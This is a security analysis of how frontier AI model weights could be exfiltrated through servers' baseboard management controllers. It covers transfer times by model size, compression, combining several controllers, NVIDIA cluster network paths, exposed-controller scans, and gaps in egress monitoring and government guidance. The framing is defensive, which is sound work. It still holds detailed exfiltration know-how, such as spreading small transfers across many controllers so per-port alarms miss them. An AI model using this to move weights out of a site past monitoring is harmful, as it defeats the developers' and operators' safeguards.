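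Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is among the largest open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 1.4 TB. The files are larger because some parts of the model stay at 16 bits and the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors. The whole model at 16 bits would take up 5.6 TB.

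Some new models are smaller. Mistral's Large 4, a French model from October 2026, has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*) and would take up 0.5 to 2 TB, depending on its precision.

A thief needs all of a model's parameters, even if the model uses only a fraction of them at a time. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, the model has 896 groups of parameters called experts and activates 16 of them for each token, so it uses only 104 billion parameters at once. But the selection changes from token to token, so a copy with only 16 experts would soon need one that was missing.

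Companies that keep their weights private generally don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders have to estimate them. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated them from how many questions about obscure facts each model answered correctly, reasoning that a model needs parameters to store facts. Li fitted the relationship between score and size on 93 open-weight models, then applied it to private ones. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 it was 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

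These ranges are wide, and above a trillion parameters they are based on only two open-weight models. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has only 236 billion parameters, far fewer than some of its predecessors, and Li treats such results as lower bounds.

Li estimates that Grok-3 and Grok-4 have about 2 trillion parameters each. A comment on Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues' *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (2026) offers a partial check. The commenter says Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, gave a figure of 3 trillion for both, which is well within Li's range for each. The commenter also cites 6 trillion for Grok-5 and suggests a general range of 1 to 10 TB for frontier models.

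The post assumes about 1 TB, which looks low for at least Anthropic, whose February 2026 risk report described its weights as "multi-terabyte". Planning for 1 to 10 TB is reasonable, but a model at the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5 would take up 30 TB at 16 bits.

### The transfer time

The transfer time is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection:

seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second

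Sending 1 TB at 100 Mbps would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours (8 trillion bits divided by 100 million bits per second). The table applies the formula to three sizes. The last column could represent a model with 5 trillion parameters at 16 bits each.

| Rate | What the rate represents | 1 TB | 1.56 TB (Kimi K3) | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 Mbps | Ordinary management requests | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 42 years |
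| 10 Mbps | More than a remote console normally uses | 9.3 days | 14 days | 93 days |
| 70 Mbps | A controller from 2012 on a shared port | 32 hours | 50 hours | 13 days |
| 100 Mbps | The limit of NC-SI | 22 hours | 35 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1 Gbps | The limit of a dedicated gigabit port | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 22 hours |

The two lowest rates come from Intel. The last two rows slightly understate the time a thief would need. A gigabit port can carry 940 Mbps in practice, and at that rate 1 TB takes 2.4 hours.

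Time grows in proportion to size. The 30 TB model would take 28 days at 100 Mbps and nearly three days at 1 Gbps.

### Why size alone gives little protection

At full speed, a server's small management controller can send terabytes of data, because it only has to pass the data along, as it does with a remote disk image. At 100 Mbps, a 10 GB image takes about 13 minutes, so 1 TB would take about 22 hours.

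Security researchers regard the size of weights as an advantage for defenders. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that weights are "extremely big" and so may be much easier to secure than most files. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* makes a similar point. But both arguments depend on a limit on outgoing traffic. If a management network has no such limit, the size of the weights only affects how long the theft takes.

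A shared port is slow by data-centre standards but fast compared with some other ways of smuggling out weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) modelled a thief who controls a company's server but must hide the stolen data in the model's answers to as many as 200,000 fake accounts. If the answers contain only text, their assumptions imply a total rate of about 0.056 Mbps. At that rate, stealing the 3.6 TB model in their example without compression would take more than 16 years, compared with 3.3 days for one controller sending at 100 Mbps.

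At the rate of ordinary management requests, the weights are indeed too large to steal in a useful amount of time. One controller would need more than four years to send 1 TB, and the model would be badly out of date by then. Moonshot, for example, went from Kimi K2 to a model with nearly three times as many parameters in about a year.

### Several controllers at once

A thief who has taken over several controllers can have each one send a different part of the weights. The total rate is then the sum of the controllers' rates, up to the capacity of any link they all share, such as the uplink from a management switch to the rest of the network.

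Ten controllers sending 90 Mbps each would reach 900 Mbps together and could send 1 TB in about two and a half hours. If they shared a 1 Gbps uplink, an eleventh controller would almost fill it, and adding more would barely shorten the transfer.

Newer equipment could be much faster. If all 18 controllers in a rack built to NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 design could use their gigabit ports fully, they would fill a 10 Gbps uplink and send 1 TB in about 13 minutes. Controllers on shared ports send data through the production network, where uplinks are usually much faster, so the slow link inside each server may be the only remaining limit.

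Slow transfers can also add up if many controllers send data at once. A thousand controllers sending 0.06 Mbps each would send 60 Mbps in total, enough to move 1 TB in 37 hours. An alarm for heavy traffic on any single port could miss this, so defenders need to measure the total traffic leaving the network as well as the traffic on each port.

Each of these controllers would need access to part of the weights. A company that serves many customers keeps copies on many servers, and a single server can hold a very large model. For example, NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026) describes running a version of Kimi K3 on eight B300 accelerators, which fit in one server. One controller might then be enough, and others would only speed up the transfer. If a model is too large for one server, it is split across servers, and the thief may need controllers in several of them.

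### How far a thief could shrink the weights

A smaller copy takes less time to send. The simplest way to make one is to store each parameter with fewer bits, which engineers call quantisation. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the transfer time by about three quarters.

Many companies have already taken this step because smaller weights are cheaper to run. Moonshot prepared Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights during the later stages of training. In Moonshot's own tests, the 4-bit model scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same as GPT-5.5. So a 4-bit model can perform well, though these results don't show how much better a 16-bit Kimi K3 would have been. A model trained without this preparation could lose more accuracy when its weights are reduced to 4 bits.

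NVIDIA's tests don't measure that loss either, because its converted version of Kimi K3 was a download of about 1.6 TB, no smaller than the original. Its engineers converted the model's experts from one 4-bit format to another and reduced some of the remaining parameters from 16 bits to 8. Scores on six benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

Other methods shrink the files without reducing the model's quality. Cloudflare's *Unweight* reports a 22% reduction in size, which would cut a 22-hour transfer to about 17 hours. The saving would probably be smaller for weights already stored at 4 bits, because they contain less redundancy.

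Brown and colleagues compressed weights much more, because a thief doesn't need the compressed weights to run efficiently, as a company does, and can spend time and computing power repairing the model after the theft. The method replaces each small group of weights with the closest match from a shared table, so the copy contains only the table and a list of which entry replaces each group. The researchers then rebuilt the model and trained it further to recover some of the lost quality.

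They tested the method on two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. It also gives each model's loss on web text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score (%) | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 3.28 |
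| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 3.22 |

Compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits per weight made it about 14 times smaller and lowered its MMLU score by only 1.6 points. If a trillion-parameter model could be compressed to the same degree, sending it at 100 Mbps would take about three hours, compared with 44 hours at 16 bits per weight.

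But MMLU understates the damage. The rise in loss from 3.28 to 3.69 means the model was about 50% more uncertain about the next token on average. The larger model fared worse, dropping 22 points on MMLU at 1.5 bits. But it also had only 50 million tokens of repair training, against a billion for the smaller model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to size.

Brown and colleagues suggest that large models may be easier to compress, perhaps down to 0.1 bits per parameter. Their evidence is that the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model remained numerically close to the originals, but they did not test how well the compressed model performed.

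There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that extreme compression would preserve a model's knowledge. Li cites research estimating that models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that used all of this capacity would lose facts if compressed to 1 bit per parameter, and nearly all of them at 0.1 bits. Further training on public text could restore some of those facts, but the thief would then be paying to train the model again.

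For now, 4 bits per parameter is a realistic size for a copy that works well, and 2 bits is plausible with some loss of quality. Anything much smaller is unproven for frontier models. If the stolen model already runs at 4 bits, compressing it to 2 would only halve the transfer time.

Heavy compression also takes a lot of computation, and a controller's processor is far too weak to compress terabytes of weights in a reasonable time. The thief would have to compress them on the host, where monitoring might detect it. Brown and colleagues left this computation out of their model of the theft. Copying weights that the company has already compressed would avoid the problem.

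### Interruptions and incomplete copies

The times in the table are for a controller that sends without stopping. If it can resume where it left off, an interruption delays the transfer only by as long as it lasts. A 22-hour transfer that could run for eight hours a day would finish on the third day.

A thief can easily resume an interrupted transfer because the weights can be sent in pieces. If the connection drops during a 16 GB piece sent at 100 Mbps, the thief would have to repeat at most 21 minutes of the transfer. Short outages and controller restarts are therefore weak protection unless they also remove the thief's access.

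Longer transfers give defenders more time to notice. Brown and colleagues assumed that defenders have the same chance of detecting the theft each day. If that chance were 5%, a thief would complete a one-day transfer 95% of the time and a nine-day transfer about 63% of the time. A four-year transfer would almost certainly fail. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption ignores that heavier traffic is easier to notice. It therefore overstates the chance of success for a thief who sends at full speed.

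It is less clear how useful a partial copy would be if defenders stopped the transfer partway. Brown and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. The assumption is sound when large parts of the model are missing. A model processes each token through a sequence of layers (93 in Kimi K3), and a copy missing half of them would be useless without extensive retraining.

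Small gaps in a stolen copy may matter less. Suppose a copy of Kimi K3 lacked 1% of the experts in every layer. If the model used its experts equally often, almost every token would be routed to a missing expert in at least one layer. But the thief could have the model use other experts instead, and further training might repair much of the damage. A copy missing the last few per cent of the weights could therefore still be dangerous.

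A slow transfer can also fail because the weights change before it finishes. Mistral, for example, gave Large 4 three weeks of extra training before releasing it. Pieces copied before and after such an update may not work together, although a thief who copied from an unchanging stored file would avoid this.

A company could also deliberately transform the weights at regular intervals, without affecting the model's answers, so that pieces taken at different times don't match. Brown and colleagues examined this defence and found a way to undo much of the transformation in a single layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder. The defence would help most against a transfer that lasted days or weeks, since a controller with a dedicated port might finish sending the weights between one change and the next.

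## Where does the management network lead, and can traffic leave the site through it?

In NVIDIA's published designs for AI clusters, the management network connects to the operator's own network at the edge of the cluster. Data from a baseboard management controller could leave the site by that path only if the operator's firewall allowed it. NVIDIA requires AI cloud providers to restrict access to the management network, and Cloudflare says it keeps its own closed to the outside. Even so, scans in 2026 found tens of thousands of controllers that anyone on the internet could contact. The scans don't show whether those controllers could send large amounts of data out, or how frontier AI developers set up their networks.

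### From the controller to the customer's network

NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD is a blueprint for clusters of hundreds or thousands of AI servers. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes its networks, in separate versions for different generations of hardware. The version for B300 accelerators, from May 2025, gives each server a dedicated port for its controller. A packet from that port to the outside world would take this path:

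1. The packet goes to a management switch, which also serves the management ports of storage systems, network switches and power equipment.
2. The management switch passes it to the spine switches, the larger switches that join the parts of the cluster.
3. A switch at the edge of the cluster hands it to the customer's network. NVIDIA recommends at least two 100 Gbps links here.
4. The customer's routers and firewalls either block the packet or forward it to an office network, another site or the internet.

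The links at the edge would not slow a theft, because one controller sending at 1 Gbps would use half a per cent of their capacity.

A server can have more than one controller on this network. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the B300 design for InfiniBand clusters also connects the controllers on each server's two BlueField network cards, making three per server.

These documents show what NVIDIA recommends. Customers can depart from the blueprint, and the largest AI developers may design their own networks.

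### A virtual network on shared cables

In NVIDIA's B300 design, management traffic beyond the management switch shares a physical Ethernet network with in-band traffic, such as software downloads and users' logins. NVIDIA keeps the two apart with virtual networks, using a technique called VXLAN.

Suppose a controller sends a temperature reading to a monitoring server. The management switch wraps the packet inside another packet that carries a number identifying the management network. The spine switches forward the outer packet without using the inner packet's addresses. The switch at the far end removes the wrapping and delivers the original packet only within the management network.

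Each virtual network also has its own routing table, the list a switch uses to decide where to send a packet next. NVIDIA's *Networking Planning and Design*, a deployment guide for GB200 and GB300 systems, numbers the management network's table 10010 and the in-band network's table 200100. A packet can't cross from one network to the other unless someone configures a connection between them.

This separation depends on the switches' settings, so a mistake in them or an intruder who controls the switches could remove it without anyone moving a cable. VXLAN also doesn't by itself limit how much data a controller sends.

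### What a route announcement does

The cluster and the customer's network exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which routers use to advertise the blocks of addresses they can reach. When the cluster announces a route to its management network, the customer's routers learn where to send packets addressed to the controllers.

Traffic in the other direction also needs routes. According to the GB200 version of NVIDIA's *Networking Planning and Design*, the BGP session lets the cluster both advertise routes to the customer's network and receive routes from it. In the B300 design, routes are announced for both the in-band and management networks.

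The deployment guide for GB200 and GB300 makes the same distinction in its address plan, which lists the management network's addresses as "routable" and those of the storage and compute networks as "non-routable". The networks that carry most of a cluster's data therefore stay inside the cluster, while the much slower management network has a path to the customer's network.

A network can be routable without being open to the internet. One sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix* gives the management network addresses beginning with 10, which are reserved for private networks. Internet routers don't carry traffic to or from such addresses, so a device at the site's edge would have to replace the controller's address with a public one.

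An announced route gives routers a path for traffic from the controllers, but that traffic can leave the site only if the customer's firewall allows it.

The firewall between the cluster and the office network matters as much as the one facing the internet. If a controller can send data to an office computer, and that computer can upload files to the internet, the data can leave the site in two stages. A defender who checks only whether controllers can reach the internet directly would miss this path.

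### The head node joins the networks

Administrators run a SuperPOD from a server called the head node. NVIDIA's *Networking*, a guide to the GB200 rack, describes two of its connections:

- *ipminet* links the head node to the out-of-band ports of every component in the rack, including the compute trays, the switches and the power shelves.
- *externalnet* links the head node to the company's network, or to the internet "if allowed".

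Each compute tray has at least two ports on ipminet, one for its own controller and one for a BlueField card. Each tray of NVLink switches, which connect the accelerators, has three. A rack with 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays therefore has at least 63 ports on a network that the head node can reach.

A computer connected to two networks passes traffic between them only if someone configures it to forward packets or runs software on it that relays data. An intruder with full control of the head node could do either, so an operator who blocks the management network's route to the outside still has to secure the head node.

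### How the designs differ

NVIDIA has changed how far it separates management traffic from other traffic. The table compares the B300 design with two versions of NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, one for GB200 (June 2025) and one for the newer Rubin NVL8 systems (April 2026).

| | B300 | GB200 | Rubin NVL8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical network | Shared with in-band traffic | Listed as separate, but the management switches connect to shared spine switches | Has its own spine switches, though one passage describes a shared physical network |
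| Link to the customer's network | No separate link described | Shared with in-band traffic | Separate link, for management only |
| Routes announced | In-band and management | In-band, management and building systems | In-band and management |

For the GB200, NVIDIA says the link to the customer carries "leaked routes" from the management network. In networking, leaking routes means deliberately copying them from one routing table into another. This creates a planned opening between two networks that the design otherwise keeps apart.

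The Rubin design has the strongest separation, but NVIDIA describes it inconsistently. It calls the management network physically and logically isolated from the production networks. Elsewhere in the same document, it says storage, in-band and out-of-band traffic run on virtual networks that share a physical network. An operator would have to trace the cables to find out which description fits a particular cluster.

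The Rubin design also puts the default route on the main link, not on the management link. A router uses its default route for packets to any address it has no specific entry for, and that route usually leads towards the internet. If the management network had no default route, its router would drop a controller's packet to an internet address without a specific entry. NVIDIA does not state that the management network lacks a default route, so the operator would need to check that too.

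A separate management link, like a dedicated port, makes controllers' traffic easier to measure and block, but it also gives the management network its own way out of the cluster. NVIDIA includes the link partly for disaster recovery, when administrators may need to reach the equipment while the main link is down.

### Why an operator might allow traffic out

Operators have ordinary reasons to let some traffic leave the management network:

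- **Alerts and logs.** The system that collects controllers' alerts and login records may be at another site or run by an outside company.
- **Vendor support.** Some hardware makers offer services that open a repair case automatically when a part fails, which requires a connection to the manufacturer. Technicians may also ask for diagnostic files.
- **Updates.** Controllers and switches need new firmware, and the simplest way to get it is to download it from the manufacturer.
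- **Time.** Accurate clocks make logs easier to compare. NVIDIA's sample configuration sets the cluster's Ethernet switches to use a public time server on the internet.
- **Building systems.** NVIDIA introduced a link to the building management system with the GB200, because of the rack's complex cooling and power needs. Its deployment guide also tells planners to check outside connections for third-party appliances such as storage.
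- **Remote administration.** Administrators may use the remote console from another site.

Most of these uses send little data out of the site. Alerts and time requests are tiny, and firmware updates are large but inbound. Diagnostic files and remote consoles send more, but normally far less than the terabytes in a frontier model's weights.

An operator can also meet most of these needs without giving the controllers any direct path to the outside. A server inside the site can collect alerts, provide the time and hold approved firmware.

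Some clusters have no outside connection. NVIDIA's *Configure Cluster Ethernet Networking* has separate installation steps for "airgapped" sites, which install software from local files instead of downloading it. Updates are slower at these sites because someone has to carry the files in.

However, a broad firewall rule is easier to maintain than a precise one. Suppose a technician needs firmware from a manufacturer whose download service uses many changing addresses. The technician might allow the whole management network to contact any address over HTTPS. That rule would also allow uploads of any size to anywhere on the internet.

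### Three degrees of separation

Management networks differ in what would have to go wrong before data could leave through them.

A physically separate management network has its own switches and cables, so a misconfigured production switch can't open a path into it. Data can leave only through a device or link that connects it to another network, such as a head node, an administrator's computer or a dedicated outside link. A defender can list these connections and check each one.

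A network that operators separate by configuration shares equipment with other traffic, as in the B300 design. It can be just as closed while the settings are right, but the defender has to check the virtual networks, routing tables and firewall rules on many devices, and recheck them whenever someone changes one.

A management network is reachable from outside if it accepts connections from the internet or an ordinary office network. An intruder then doesn't need to break into the site first, and the main remaining barriers are the controller's own login and the quality of its software.

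A management network that is physically separate from the production network can still be reachable from outside. An operator could build it with its own cables and then connect it to the internet through a poorly configured firewall. Stealing weights through a controller depends on whether the management network leads out of the site, not on whether it is separate from production.

### What NVIDIA requires and what Cloudflare does

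NVIDIA's rules for companies that rent out its hardware are stricter than those in its SuperPOD documents. *Security and Identity Management*, part of NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds, requires controllers to be on a dedicated, restricted network. The provider must block direct access from the public internet and general corporate networks. Administrators may enter only through a hardened gateway machine, often called a bastion or jump host.

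The requirement accepts either physical separation or separation by configuration. It also allows the route announcements in the SuperPOD designs, but only if a firewall blocks direct connections from the corporate network that receives those routes. An operator who followed the SuperPOD design without adding this firewall could fail the requirement.

The rule about controllers mainly concerns inbound access, but other requirements on the same list come closer to limiting outbound traffic. Providers must filter all traffic by source and destination address, port and protocol. They must also specify which equipment enforces the filtering and where it sits in the traffic's path. These rules could confine controllers to a few approved destinations, but they don't limit how much data a controller may send there.

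NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for its cloud partners, describes a matching layout. Each compute tray has a 1 Gbps connection to the out-of-band network, which the guide calls the "Secure Management Network." A separate group of machines, including firewalls, forms the boundary with the outside world.

Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, has published a rare account of an operator's own practice. In *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, Chamorro and Weekly write that the company's out-of-band networks are not exposed to the outside world and can be reached only within their own data centres. Staff must connect through jump hosts and the company's login service, which checks who they are and what they may access.

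This is the company's own description, from a post written in about 2022, and it also covers access from outside more than outgoing traffic. Still, it shows that a company with a very large number of sites considers this kind of isolation practical.

Other large operators may do the same. On a podcast from the firmware security company Eclypsium, a researcher said that organisations with many controllers are usually careful about where they connect them, because putting them on an ordinary internal or customer network is an obvious risk. This is one specialist's impression.

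### How many controllers are reachable from the internet

In 2026, Moore measured the exposed part of the internet by contacting 170,869 addresses listed by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Of these, 126,151 answered.

| Type of device | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseboard management controller | 83,659 | 66.3% |
| Probable decoy | 27,796 | 22.0% |
| Unidentified | 6,754 | 5.4% |
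| Serial console server | 6,345 | 5.0% |
| Other management devices | 1,597 | 1.3% |

The decoys imitate real equipment, usually so that researchers can study attackers. Moore identified them with nine rules of thumb, such as an unusually large number of open ports, so some may be misclassified. The 83,659 controllers do not include decoys, and if decoys are also left out of the total, controllers make up about 85% of the addresses that answered. Another slide in the same talk gives slightly lower totals, 82,455 controllers among 125,430 devices.

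Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports a lower count, published in July 2026 by the data centre security company Lava, of 36,872 controllers on the public internet. The counts differ mainly because Lava included only controllers that answered through IPMI, the older management protocol, while Moore also counted those that answered in other ways. In Moore's scan, 40,634 addresses answered IPMI, although another slide puts the number at 50,945.

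Lava also used Shodan, so the two studies are not fully independent, but together they still make it very likely that tens of thousands of controllers are exposed. Moore cites a 2013 census that found about 100,000, though differences in method make it hard to say how much exposure has fallen since.

Some operators may not know that their controllers are exposed. Moore warns that when a public-facing server shares a network port with its controller, the controller can unexpectedly end up on the internet.

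Isolating the management network may matter more than securing the controllers. Moore ran the same tests on 130,448 devices from corporate inventories, almost all of them controllers. Without requiring a login, about 47% disclosed a password hash (a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can try to guess), compared with 19% on the internet, or about 24% without the decoys. If the inventories are typical, many controllers on internal networks would be easy targets for an intruder who reached them.

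### What the scans leave open

A scan tests whether someone outside can open a connection to a controller. Theft depends on whether the controller can send large amounts of data out, which is a different permission. Many firewalls track who started each connection, so they can let a controller reply to an outside request and still block any connection the controller tries to start.

If a controller is reachable, its replies can therefore leave, even if other outbound traffic is blocked. Those replies can carry data, so an operator shouldn't treat a block on new outbound connections as a limit on egress.

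A management network can block incoming connections, and so not appear in either scan, but still let data out. A home router, for example, typically rejects connections from outside but lets every device in the house contact any website. If a management network has the same rules, a compromised controller on it could upload data freely. None of these studies counted such networks, which may matter more for the theft of weights than the exposed ones do.

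The counts also measure addresses, not companies or machines. BTW Media notes that Lava's figure comes from a scan on 6 May and that a single address can lead to several systems or be reassigned. Neither study shows how many data centres the addresses represent.

Only one case in these studies clearly involves AI hardware. Lava tested two neighbouring addresses at an American company that rents out servers with accelerators and whose published policy permits such tests. The researchers recovered the factory passwords of both controllers and stopped without logging in. They reported the problem the same day, and the company fixed it. The case shows that a provider of AI hardware can leave controllers exposed to the internet, but it does not show whether those servers held valuable weights.

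Neither scan was designed to measure frontier developers, and neither identifies any controller as belonging to one. Such companies have strong reasons to keep their controllers off the internet, and probably do. Determining whether their management networks allow outbound traffic would require access to their firewall rules and traffic records.

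## Does anyone watch what leaves the management network?

A baseboard management controller normally sends so little data that a defender who measured its traffic should easily notice a transfer running at full speed for hours. US government guidance advises operators to restrict what leaves management networks. Since 2024 it has also recommended recording that traffic, although the most detailed advice is for telecoms equipment, not servers. No public survey or audit appears to have measured how many operators do so. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems holding its weights, but did not say whether those limits cover management networks.

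### What a defender can measure

The cheapest tool is the switch port's byte counter. Monitoring software typically reads it every few minutes and subtracts the previous reading to find how much data has passed since. A controller sending 90 Mbps through a dedicated port would add about 3.4 GB every five minutes. The switch counts input and output separately, and data sent by the controller counts as input. The counter doesn't record where the data went.

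Some older counters are also too small. A 32-bit counter returns to zero after about 4.3 GB, which takes 34 seconds at 1 Gbps. Software that read it every five minutes would miss most of the traffic, so a gigabit port needs the 64-bit counters that modern switches usually provide.

Flow records also show where traffic went. Each one summarises an exchange between two machines, like an entry on an itemised phone bill, and lists both addresses, the protocol, the times and the number of bytes. Routers, firewalls and some switches send these records to a collector, usually in NetFlow or IPFIX format.

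Some devices examine only a sample of packets to reduce their processing load. Sampling matters little for something as large as model weights. Sending 1 TB takes roughly 700 million full-size packets, so a device that examined one in every thousand would still examine about 700,000.

Where the device sits matters more. In NVIDIA's B300 design, management packets cross the spine switches inside other packets, so a flow record from a spine switch may show only the addresses of the switches at either end. Address translation at the edge of the site causes a similar problem, because records from beyond it show a public address that many machines share. IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint government advisory about router intrusions, warns that the intruders hid stolen data among the heavy traffic at points like these. Defenders get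 a clearer record on the management network itself, before its traffic mixes with other traffic.

A network sensor receives a copy of each packet, usually from a switch. It can search the contents for known signs of an attack, but only if it can read them. NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) recommends encrypting all management traffic, which protects administrators' passwords and console sessions. That encryption also keeps a sensor from distinguishing a diagnostic file from a piece of a model.

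Encryption doesn't hide the size, timing or immediate destination of a transfer, but that destination may not be the final one. If a controller sent data to the head node, which then passed it on, records near the controller would show only the first step. IC3 advises defenders to look for abnormal volumes of file transfers to internal servers, where intruders may collect data before moving it out.

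All of these records depend on equipment that an intruder might also control. According to IC3, intruders have cleared the logs on network devices and stopped the devices from forwarding them. A collector on a separate machine keeps the records that arrived before the tampering, and a sudden gap in them is a reason to investigate.

### What ordinary traffic looks like

In Intel's 2013 paper on NC-SI, Kutch measured normal management traffic using a program that asked a controller for information, waited for the reply and immediately asked again. The program generated about 0.06 Mbps. Real monitoring software might request a temperature only once a minute, so this figure is closer to a maximum for one machine making requests than to an average.

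Remote consoles use more bandwidth because the controller has to send pictures of the host's screen, but Kutch found that they used much less than 10 Mbps. He described outgoing traffic above a few Mbps as "rare, if not non-existent".

The table compares these rates with a transfer at full speed. The last column shows how much data would pass in 24 hours if the activity never stopped.

| Activity | Main direction | Rate | Data in 24 hours |
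|---|---|---|---|
| Constant requests for readings | Both | About 0.06 Mbps | 0.65 GB |
| Remote console | Out of the controller | Well under 10 Mbps | Well under 108 GB |
| Full-speed transfer, shared port | Out of the controller | About 90 Mbps | 970 GB |
| Full-speed transfer, dedicated gigabit port | Out of the controller | Up to 940 Mbps | Up to 10 TB |

A controller sending at full speed through a shared port would send about 1,500 times as much data as one answering constant requests. The gap between theft and remote console traffic is smaller, but consoles are not normally open all day. Even at 10 Mbps, an eight-hour session would transfer only 36 GB, and a controller sending 90 Mbps would pass that total in under an hour. Daily totals are therefore a better basis for an alarm than momentary speeds.

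Intel's figures are more than 13 years old. Redfish messages are longer than IPMI's, screens have more pixels, and newer servers have more sensors to report on. An operator would need to measure its own network before setting an alarm, but ordinary traffic would resemble a terabyte transfer only if it had grown enormously.

Some legitimate work, such as mounting remote disk images and updating firmware, produces heavy traffic, but almost all of it goes into the controller. A remote installation could look like theft on a graph that combines both directions, but graphing them separately would show that the controller's outgoing traffic stays low.

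Crash dumps and other diagnostic files are harder to distinguish from theft, because the controller sends them out. Intel's paper gives no figures for them. If the controller stores a file before sending it, the file can't be larger than the controller's storage, which on most current hardware is probably a few gigabytes at most. A file that size would take minutes to send, compared with about a day for a terabyte on a shared port. Defenders can also check whether the server had crashed.

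A transfer can be harder to notice on a large network. If software constantly polled 10,000 controllers at Kutch's rate, the requests and replies would total 600 Mbps. One controller sending 90 Mbps would be obvious on its own switch port but much less so on a link carrying all of that traffic.

### What official guidance recommends

In their 2023 guidance for these controllers, NSA and CISA deal with outgoing traffic mainly by recommending that operators block it. Industrial Cyber quotes their advice to "Limit or block BMC access to the internet". If a controller needs the internet for an update, the operator should allow only the traffic the update needs, and only during the download. The agencies also advise limiting which machines can communicate with controllers.

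The guidance recommends monitoring the controllers' firmware. It says operators should regularly capture and inspect the firmware, and respond to alerts about unexpected changes. NSA's summary of the guidance likewise lists monitoring the controllers' integrity, but not their traffic. Firmware checks would not reveal how much data a controller had sent.

That same week CISA issued a binding directive requiring federal civilian agencies to take management interfaces off the internet or put a separate access control in front of them. The implementation guidance, CISA's *BOD 23-02*, names HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC as examples of such interfaces. CISA scans for exposed interfaces itself and expects agencies to fix them within 14 days.

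The directive sets no requirement for outgoing traffic. An agency can comply by giving its controllers private addresses, even if its network edge translates those addresses and lets the controllers upload data. Incoming access probably gets more attention partly because an outsider can test it with a scan, while testing outgoing access requires a machine inside the network.

NSA's 2020 guidance on out-of-band networks recommends checking logs for unauthorised logins, unauthorised reboots and wrong settings, but does not mention monitoring traffic volume. It also recommends permitting only the services that administrators need. Several of the services it lists, such as SFTP, transfer files, so a controller could send a great deal of data using only permitted services.

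Later guidance is more specific, largely in response to Chinese state-backed intrusions into telecoms companies. In December 2024, CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, issued with agencies from the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, recommended:

- collecting flow records at the main points where traffic enters and leaves the network
- establishing what normal traffic looks like and raising alerts for departures from it
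- refusing traffic in both directions unless a rule permits it, and logging every refusal
- mapping every entry to and exit from the management network

The last item addresses the problem from the previous section, because a defender can't measure an exit that nobody has found. Logging refused connections also helps, because it records a controller's repeated attempts to reach an unknown address even when the firewall blocks them.

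The 2025 advisory from IC3 comes closest to describing data theft through a management network. It tells operators to block all traffic leaving that network except to approved systems, such as log collectors, partly to prevent "exfiltration paths". It also recommends collecting flow records there, but mainly to find a hidden login service that intruders had used on Cisco routers.

Both documents are mainly for people who run routers and switches. CISA says its advice may also apply to other organisations with equipment on their own premises, and the methods aren't specific to telecoms. But an AI company that looked only for guidance on server controllers would find the 2023 advice, which is weaker on monitoring. Neither of the later documents specifies how much outgoing data should trigger an alarm, so each operator has to set its own threshold.

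Vendors' advice is usually vaguer. IBM's *IPMI best practices* recommends monitoring the management network for "abnormal activity". *IPMI Security for Datacenters and Compute Clusters*, which the cluster seller Microway adapted from a Supermicro guide, suggests looking for unusual traffic between controllers and other machines. An administrator could follow either recommendation by reviewing failed logins, without ever checking how many bytes were sent.

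*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the policy group Foundation for American Innovation, finds that the most widely used security standards were not designed for sites that train frontier models. It recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive category, and monitoring it "where possible".

The foundation also warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the amount of data moving through an AI cluster. This is a serious problem for the networks that connect accelerators but much less of one for management networks, because a controller's port in the designs described earlier runs at 1 Gbps at most, a rate ordinary equipment can easily measure.

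### What the controller records about itself

A controller could in principle filter and log its own network traffic, but the open-source software OpenBMC provides no support for this, according to its security documentation. A February 2025 copy of the same document, *Network Security Considerations*, still states that "OpenBMC does not have a firewall."

Later releases and commercial products based on OpenBMC may differ. The project leaves final responsibility for security to the companies that build on it, and a manufacturer could enable packet filtering in Linux, which handles the controller's network traffic. OpenBMC recommends that network services log every login attempt. Those logs could help investigators work out how an intruder got in, but they would not measure what the intruder sent out.

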